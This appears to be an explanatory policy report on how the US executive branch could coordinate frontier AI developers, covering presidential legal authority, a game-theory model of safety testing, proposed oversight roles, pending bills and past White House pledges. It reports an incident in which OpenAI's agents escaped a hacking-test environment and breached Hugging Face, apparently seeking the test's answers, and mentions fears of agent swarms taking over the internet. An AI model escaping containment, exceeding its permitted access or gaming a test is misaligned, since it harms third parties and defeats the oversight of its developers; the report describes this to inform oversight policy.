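# How the US executive branch could coordinate frontier AI developers, with the precedents from nuclear power, aviation and medicines

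## What executive coordination means, and where the president's power comes from

Executive coordination of frontier AI means that the US executive branch (the president, the White House staff, and the federal departments and agencies) tries to get the companies building the most capable AI systems to act together on safety, using powers the government already holds. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete hard, so a safety measure that delays one of them or raises its expenses can give the others an advantage. Congress could settle much of this by statute but so far has not, so the executive branch must rely on older laws, the government's buying power, and persuasion.

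The subject became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had got out of the test environment during an internal test of hacking ability, and said they were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It asked two outside research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other leading developers disclosed incidents too, and a law firm's review, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describes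 a wave of autonomous breaches. None of the incidents that developers had reported by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No federal statute required frontier developers, as such, to test a model before release or to report such an incident. Both requirements were still proposals in Congress on 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

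### Two developers deciding whether to test

Coordinating rival companies means getting them to take compatible actions, such as all testing new models before release or all reporting accidents in the same form. The companies still make the decisions, while the government tries to influence what each expects the others to do. A government that wants more testing could instead regulate, by banning the release of untested models and punishing violators. It could also pay for the tests, or own the laboratory and make the decision itself. The boundaries between these approaches are loose in practice, because rivals sometimes cooperate only when they face a penalty for refusing.

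Suppose two developers each have a model almost ready and must choose whether to test it for dangerous abilities or release it at once without testing. Each outcome earns a company points, and more is better. If both test, each gets 3. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both skip them, neither gains a lead, both risk an accident, and each gets 2.

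| What one developer gets | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 3 | 1 |
| It skips | 4 | 2 |
| It skips and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| It skips, where skipping alone earns only 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the original numbers, a developer scores one point more by skipping the tests than by running them, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore skip and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test doesn't solve it, because a company that fully believes its rival will test still gains by skipping.

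A penalty of 2 for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other. If the rival tests, the payoff from skipping falls from 4 to 2, while testing yields 3. If the rival skips, the payoff from skipping falls from 2 to 0, while testing yields 1. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided it is certain. If the government catches only half of those who skip, a penalty of 2 averages 1, and the two choices are equally good for the developer.

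The incentives also change if there is no penalty but large customers are reluctant to buy untested models, so that a developer that skips testing while its rival tests earns 2 rather than 4. Each developer then does better by testing if it expects its rival to test (3 against 2), and by skipping if it expects its rival to skip (2 against 1). Because skipping earns 2 either way, while testing earns either 3 or 1, testing is worthwhile for a developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to test. A meeting at which each developer commits to testing in front of the other could supply that confidence without a penalty or a new law.

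The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that they will all test. If it has five rivals acting independently, and one skipping the tests is enough to spoil the result, each rival has to be about 87% likely to test before testing is worthwhile for the developer. It is unclear which set of numbers fits the AI industry, and the answer probably differs from one safety measure to the next. Sharing a warning about a software flaw is a small burden, but holding back a flagship model for months while a rival sells its own looks much more like the case where only a penalty works.

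### Statutes, rules and orders

The government can penalize a company only if a law authorizes it. Congress passes statutes, which bind companies directly, and often authorizes an agency to fill in the details with rules that companies must also obey. For example, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, now in committee, on 10 November 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to write rules requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of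 any AI law as uncertain.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, normally to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, though nobody seriously doubts that he may. However, an order has the force of law only if it draws on a power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president or one that Congress has delegated to him, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

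This is why an executive order cannot by itself oblige a company to do anything. The president can instruct the Secretary of Commerce because the secretary works for him, but he has no such authority over OpenAI. Two of the orders that Richards discusses show the difference. Harry Truman desegregated the armed forces by order in 1948, citing his authority as their commander in chief. Donald Trump had no such authority over meat and poultry plants when he acted to keep them open during the pandemic in April 2020, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any duty on the meat companies would have come from that statute, which the order invoked. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump claimed no comparable power over AI developers and told officials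 to design a voluntary testing scheme.

Orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Biden had told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require developers of models with potential military uses to submit reports, including the results of their safety tests. The rescission ended that instruction but left the statute in force. Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power, or approve an order afterwards if its legal basis is in doubt. Courts cannot review the president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, but they can review what an agency does to carry out his order. A developer that objected would therefore usually sue the agency.

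### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on the limits of presidential power over private companies dates from 1952. With a steelworkers' strike looming during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued and won. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority of the Supreme Court that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Judges have since leaned more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject:

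1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its maximum, since he has his own authority plus everything Congress can delegate, and the burden of persuasion falls heavily on whoever challenges him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where Congress may share the authority and events may decide more than legal theory.
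3. The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb": he has his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

The government conceded that no statute authorised the steel seizure, so Truman could not claim presidential power at its maximum. Jackson also counted three statutory policies that were inconsistent with the seizure, none of which Truman had invoked. Two let the government take property for its own needs, either by seizing a plant that failed to fill compulsory government orders or by compulsory purchase. The third was the procedure in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 for labour disputes that threatened the wider economy. While debating that act, Congress considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes. The act, which it passed over Truman's veto, instead gave him a way to have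 strikers sent back to work for 80 days, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes. Presidential power over the seizure was therefore at its lowest ebb, and the Court struck the seizure down.

Truman's lawyers had also argued that his command of the armed forces and the emergency itself gave him the power to act. Jackson allowed a president wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but almost none to use military command to control domestic industry. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew what emergencies were, and may have suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". A president who shut down an AI training run on national security grounds alone would face both objections.

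If a president instead ordered every frontier developer to submit new models for testing, and cited no statute, the order would probably fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither required such tests nor ruled them out. That silence would give the president only weak support. The Supreme Court treated Congress's silence as consent in a 1915 case, but presidents had already issued at least 252 similar orders, all setting aside public land. No such history exists for AI, and an unreleased model is private property. The president's position could weaken further if Congress voted down mandatory testing, since a challenger could cite that vote, just as the steel companies' side could cite Congress's 1947 refusal to authorize seizures.

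Government lawyers will therefore look for an existing statute, and the dispute will be about how broadly it can be read. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court considered tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" importation, among other things. The Court held by six votes to three that this power did not include tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also required clear congressional authorisation for so large a power, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and a testing requirement is not a tax, so the ruling does not decide whether a president could use an existing statute to require AI testing. But it does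 make relying on a broad reading of a general verb in an old statute riskier than before.

None of this restricts what a president may ask for. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, and inviting them did not require a statute.

### The offices involved

Invitations to the companies come from White House staff, including the chief of staff, the national security adviser, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates policy on computer security. These staff have no legal power of their own over companies. Their influence comes from speaking for the president and assigning work to the agencies. In the spring of 2026, they briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models, Axios reported.

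The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, and in May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department also controls exports of sensitive technology, which it can forbid without a company's agreement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), on 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

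Two security agencies supply much of the technical expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect classified networks. Under the order in the Federal Register, the NSA's director decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian government systems and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs. CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies, but not to AI companies.

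The Treasury, which handles public finance and has close ties to the banks, was assigned to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software flaws that AI finds and prioritize the fixes. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime and enforces the antitrust laws, which matter whenever competitors agree to act alike. Its Office of Legal Counsel checks draft executive orders for legality before the president signs them.

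The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices and anticompetitive conduct. It can write binding rules, decide cases itself and sue in federal court. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced in October. For about ninety years a president could remove an FTC commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. A president can now dismiss commissioners who will not follow his policy towards AI companies, though the commission still has only the powers that Congress gave it.

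## The roles proposed for the executive, and the arguments for and against

Officials, company heads and campaigners have proposed five roles for the executive branch in dealing with frontier developers. The roles differ most in what the government may do when a company refuses to cooperate.

| Role | What the government wants from a company | What it may do if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
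| Convener | To attend talks and make promises | Criticise it in public |
| Tester | To hand over a model for examination before release | Nothing, unless a statute sets a penalty |
| Receiver of incident reports | To tell officials about accidents and near misses | Nothing, unless a statute sets a penalty |
| Sponsor of an agreement on pace | To accept limits on its speed alongside its rivals | Go ahead with the others, or drop the agreement |
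| Gatekeeper of releases | To wait for permission, or withdraw a model on demand | Block the model and punish the company |

Testing and reporting can each be voluntary or compulsory, and much of the argument in 2026 was about moving from one to the other.

### Convening, testing and reporting

In the spring of 2026 the White House was considering an order to form a working group of technology executives and officials on the oversight of new models, Quartz reported. One option was loosely based on Britain's approach, in which several agencies share the job of confirming that models meet safety benchmarks. A working group like this is a convener, which can recommend rules that any company may ignore.

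By late May the White House had drafted an order on testing. Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could then let officials and "trusted partners" look for security flaws before the public got access. The draft set this testing period at 90 days or more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it to the "kick the tires" period that Kevin Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, so a company could decline without penalty. Trump called off the signing about three hours before it was due, then signed an order with the same title in June.

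Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Mandatory testing alone would not give the government a veto, because a company could be required to submit its model but still be free to release it whatever the testers found.

OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules. Its June blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits and conditions on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these obligations need to be introduced in sequence and that the blueprint doesn't state the prerequisites. Auditors, for instance, need an agreed standard to audit against. By mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google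 DeepMind had all published similar proposals, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. The developers could still disagree about whether the tester should answer to the government.

Incident reporting has drawn less opposition. Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced on 21 July, would combine a testing framework with voluntary reporting, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reporting and cover loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. The Hugging Face breach shows how reporting could help. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself as responsible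 five days later. An office that received reports from both companies could have connected them sooner, but only if OpenAI had already noticed what its agents were doing.

### An agreement on pace

Also in July, employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to help the world control the speed of AI development. They singled out the danger of AI systems designing their own successors faster than people can follow. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many signers didn't want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down at some point, with support from a third party.

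Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the idea into a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones of the time. He thinks they can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

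His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He says that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
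3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

The evaluators are meant to make each developer more confident that its rivals are keeping to a later agreement on the pace of development.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He added on 13 September that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed independent evaluators, but warned against leaving control of AI to a handful of entities. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, and in May he had reportedly opposed even the voluntary testing order.

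Amodei's second step needs a willing sponsor in government, and President Trump was not one. On 14 September he dismissed the calls for a slowdown and described the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The companies can carry out much of the first step without his support, but the third step is diplomacy with foreign governments, which companies cannot conduct.

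### Power over releases

Gatekeeping is the only one of the five roles in which the government can always override a company. Amodei proposed such a role in June, with a federal agency able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aircraft must pass technical inspection, The Decoder reported. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had raised the idea of approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebutted him. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, with industry input, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

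The executive could approve every model before release, or it could have only an emergency power to stop releases. An understaffed or hesitant agency would keep safe models off the market if they needed its approval, but would let dangerous ones through if developers could release models unless it intervened.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* favours the emergency version. The left-leaning think tank says Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to override him. It supports this mainly because it believes the administration already controls releases without any such checks.

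### The case for acting through the executive

Supporters of executive action point to its speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and the record in Congress supports this view. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The executive finished a framework for voluntary testing about two months after the June order.

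The executive can change course just as quickly. Trump dropped the May order after a call from a former adviser on the morning of the signing, which Frazier and Rozenshtein take as a sign that there is no reliable process for settling disputes over frontier AI. The quickest action of the summer relied on an existing statute. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use. The order invoked no such statute for testing, which stayed voluntary. Speed is therefore a good argument for using the powers Congress has already granted, but it doesn't give the executive new ones.

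Another argument is that the executive knows things that nobody else does. Its intelligence agencies study foreign hackers and know some of the weak points in the government's own systems, which is why the June order has the NSA set the threshold for covered models. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks but much less so for loss of control, because the company that trains a model has the best evidence about how it behaves in training. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies for that reason. A secret benchmark also prevents the public and a developer's rivals from checking whether officials have applied it fairly. And Congress could assign the same work to the NSA by statute.

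Supporters of an executive role also argue that only the government can protect rival developers from antitrust law when they coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the companies that working together will attract regulators' attention. According to an essay in Lawfare, uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation on safety even where the law might permit it, and a coordinated pause is the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

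Altman and Amodei seem to disagree partly because they are talking about different things. A company can admit evaluators or publish its safety methods without making any agreement with a rival, so Altman is right that this work can start now. A joint limit on how fast competitors improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so Amodei's caution about that is well founded. The word "only" is too strong, though. Congress could pass an exemption itself, and an informal assurance from the Justice Department would not stop a state or a customer from suing.

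The most distinctive role proposed for the executive is to give companies the antitrust permission they need to slow down together, but this helps only if the president wants them to slow down.

### The case against

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI and crypto czar, made the call that stopped the May order. He reportedly told the president that people in the industry feared a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

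The draft's clause against licensing only partly answers his objection. Once most developers submit their models, one that refuses looks as if it has something to hide, and large customers may start to insist on a government review. Officials also control contracts and export licences, so they can penalise refusal without writing a rule. The company would then struggle to find an order it could challenge in court.

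Events soon supported part of his prediction. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. But agencies did not finish the voluntary testing framework until August, so it cannot explain the pressure on OpenAI in June. The government had informal power over releases whether or not there was a review scheme. Ball calls the alternative to a settled procedure "opaque and essentially lawless", and Sacks's objection is not a reason to prefer it.

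Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, has a more practical objection. He pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, if each review took 90 days, the government would be reviewing about six models at any one time. A team that could examine only one at a time would have to finish each in about 15 days to avoid a queue. A queue delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, and it lets officials choose whose model goes first. Frazier and Rozenshtein support pre-release review but concede that the government's testing office may lack the resources for it. Shortening the review, or limiting it to the few models above a high threshold, would reduce the problem.

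Trump cited competition with China as his reason for postponing the order. How much a review would reduce America's lead depends on what has to wait. During a 90-day hold on release, a developer loses sales and what it would have learned from users, but it can go on training the next model. The delay would grow over time only if that income or information were essential to the next model. An agreement on pace slows training itself, so the objection about China is much stronger in that case. Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, but that depends on how large the lead is and on whether China slows down too. A lack of review could also threaten the lead, since Frazier and Rozenshtein note that big companies may hold back from using new models if nobody has vetted them.

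Favouritism is a more serious problem for the gatekeeper than for the convener, because the gatekeeper decides who may sell. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model but not the opposition, or who holds back one company's model while a rival in which his family has invested releases its own. In a real case, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed within months. The centre concedes that the controls may have been legitimate, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to restrict a model that month. But the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for security reasons or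 to punish the company.

Critics also fear capture, in which the largest companies shape oversight to serve their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. A limit on speed could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Critics who fear capture would reply that leaders call for regulation when it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them.

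In May, however, industry influence worked in the other direction. Musk and Zuckerberg, as well as Sacks, reportedly opposed the draft, and it failed within two days of reaching the private sector, although OpenAI reportedly supported it. Large companies disagree about what suits them, and an informal process favors whichever of them speaks to the president last. Published criteria and open comment would weaken that advantage, whether an agency or Congress introduced them.

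The remaining objection is that the next president can undo all of it, as Trump undid Biden's reporting requirement. This matters most for roles that take years to produce benefits. A company can attend a meeting even if there may never be another, but it has less reason to build a reporting system, or to give up a lead under an agreement on pace, if the government's commitments may last only until the next inauguration. One advantage of easy reversal is that a bad order is easier to remove than a bad statute.

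### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two House bills, both introduced on 23 July, would address some of these objections by writing the executive's powers into law. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places more duties on larger companies. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and publish a report before deploying a new model, according to BillTrack50. Private verification bodies, which a new under secretary of commerce would license, would also continually assess the very largest developers. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's summary (2026), the bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether those bodies remain independent of the AI industry, which directly addresses the fear of capture.

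The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not have to wait for permission. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Wilful violators would risk up to ten years in prison. A written finding, a time limit and a court hearing would make favouritism harder to hide, although the president could still dismiss the secretary at will.

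The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and, where an operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The maximum fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue from a system at that minimum, but less than the daily revenue from one that earns more than $7.3 billion a year.

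The bill might also miss the kind of event that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power extends to development and internal use, so it fits that case better. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a federal shutdown power would stop such an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that companies would aim for the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That objection applies to most safety rules, but his doubt that a shutdown would come in time is harder to dismiss, since agents can do a great deal of damage while officials are still consulting one another.

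Neither bill had become law by the start of December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, who had just won a post in the Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the end of the year. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November and is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it wouldn't override stricter state laws, and may go ahead without him. She had released only a summary of the changes by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

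## Meetings and pledges: how the White House has gathered the companies

Neither bill gives the executive any power yet, so its dealings with developers still depend largely on invitations and promises. The table lists the main occasions since 2023 when the White House, or a department acting for the president, gathered the companies over AI safety.

| Occasion | Companies | Led by | Written result | What the public could read |
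|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, 4 May 2023 | Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vice President Harris | No agreement | A summary |
| Pledges, 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | President Biden | Eight commitments | Full text |
| Pledges, 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Commerce secretary and chief of staff | The same eight | Full text |
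| Pledge, July 2024 | Apple | No meeting | The same eight | An announcement |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 to January 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and others | Homeland Security secretary | Guidance on AI in critical infrastructure | Full text |
| Cancelled signing, 21 May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | President Trump | A draft order | A leaked draft |
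| Briefing, 4 August 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, smaller firms | Administration officials | A framework for reviewing models | Nothing |
| Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | President Trump | Four layers of control | Full text |
| Meeting, 3 December 2026 | The same six | Heads of the Super Intelligence Force | Dates for carrying out the Accord | A statement |

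### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Kamala Harris led the meeting of 4 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Joe Biden joined briefly. She and the four chief executives discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how outsiders could check that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. Nobody signed anything, but the White House published a short summary, and Harris said afterwards that the companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility to make their products safe. The same day, the White House announced that several developers would let visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, attack their models that August. More than 2,000 people took part.

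On 21 July, eleven weeks after the meeting, Biden hosted seven companies to announce the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers and have outsiders do the same, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and the government. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark sound and images made by AI, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two promises were to study risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

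The July promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). A company that never surpassed GPT-4 and its contemporaries would have had no models they covered. In September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, gathered more companies to sign (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). This time the promises covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so they could also apply to firms behind the frontier. The White House announced Apple's signature ten months later, in a progress report on Biden's AI order.

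O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in July 2023 that the White House meant the promises as an immediate step while it pressed Congress for laws. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, was doubtful, saying that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges. The companies agreed to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Congress has passed no such law for frontier developers, and Trump's rescission of Biden's order did not cancel the promises, so they formally remain in effect.

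Biden's order also produced a standing body, the AI Safety and Security Board. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced its 22 members in April 2024. They were to advise him on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Besides AI companies, the board included the heads of an airline and an oil company, civil rights groups, a governor and a mayor, but no one from Meta or xAI. In November the department published voluntary guidance, developed with the board, on which precautions cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each take. Unlike the signing ceremonies, the board met more than once and brought developers together with the industries that depend on them. But on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary was able to end it with a single memo, which terminated the memberships of all the department's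 advisory committees. The board had lasted less than nine months.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out. They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations. For each of the 16 companies, they searched what the company itself had published up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

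The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

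Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, at 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that is too high to be consistent with its own company scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this item, and none got full marks. Only Anthropic had described an insider-risk programme. The second-lowest score, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

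A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how. Meta also published the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect than its rivals. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies that generated no audio or images automatically received the points for marking them, and a company could earn a point for a step that helped keep a promise even if it also did something that worked against that promise. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the share of promises kept, though it is better evidence of how much an outsider could confirm.

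That is still a serious weakness if a pledge is meant to coordinate developers, because a developer that will test only if its rivals do needs to see whether they are testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a publicly known arrangement for sharing confidential information with the government, through testing agreements with the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI.

The study cannot show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, and the Frontier Model Forum's members may have scored well because they already cared about safety. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's line of business, and require some public proof, such as a report six months after signing.

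### A cancelled signing and a closed briefing

The Trump White House gathered AI companies for other purposes before it turned to safety. In December 2025, officials met 24 technology companies to discuss the use of AI in government science (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lists Trump's main AI measures of 2025, including a plan to remove burdensome regulations and an order against inconsistent state laws.

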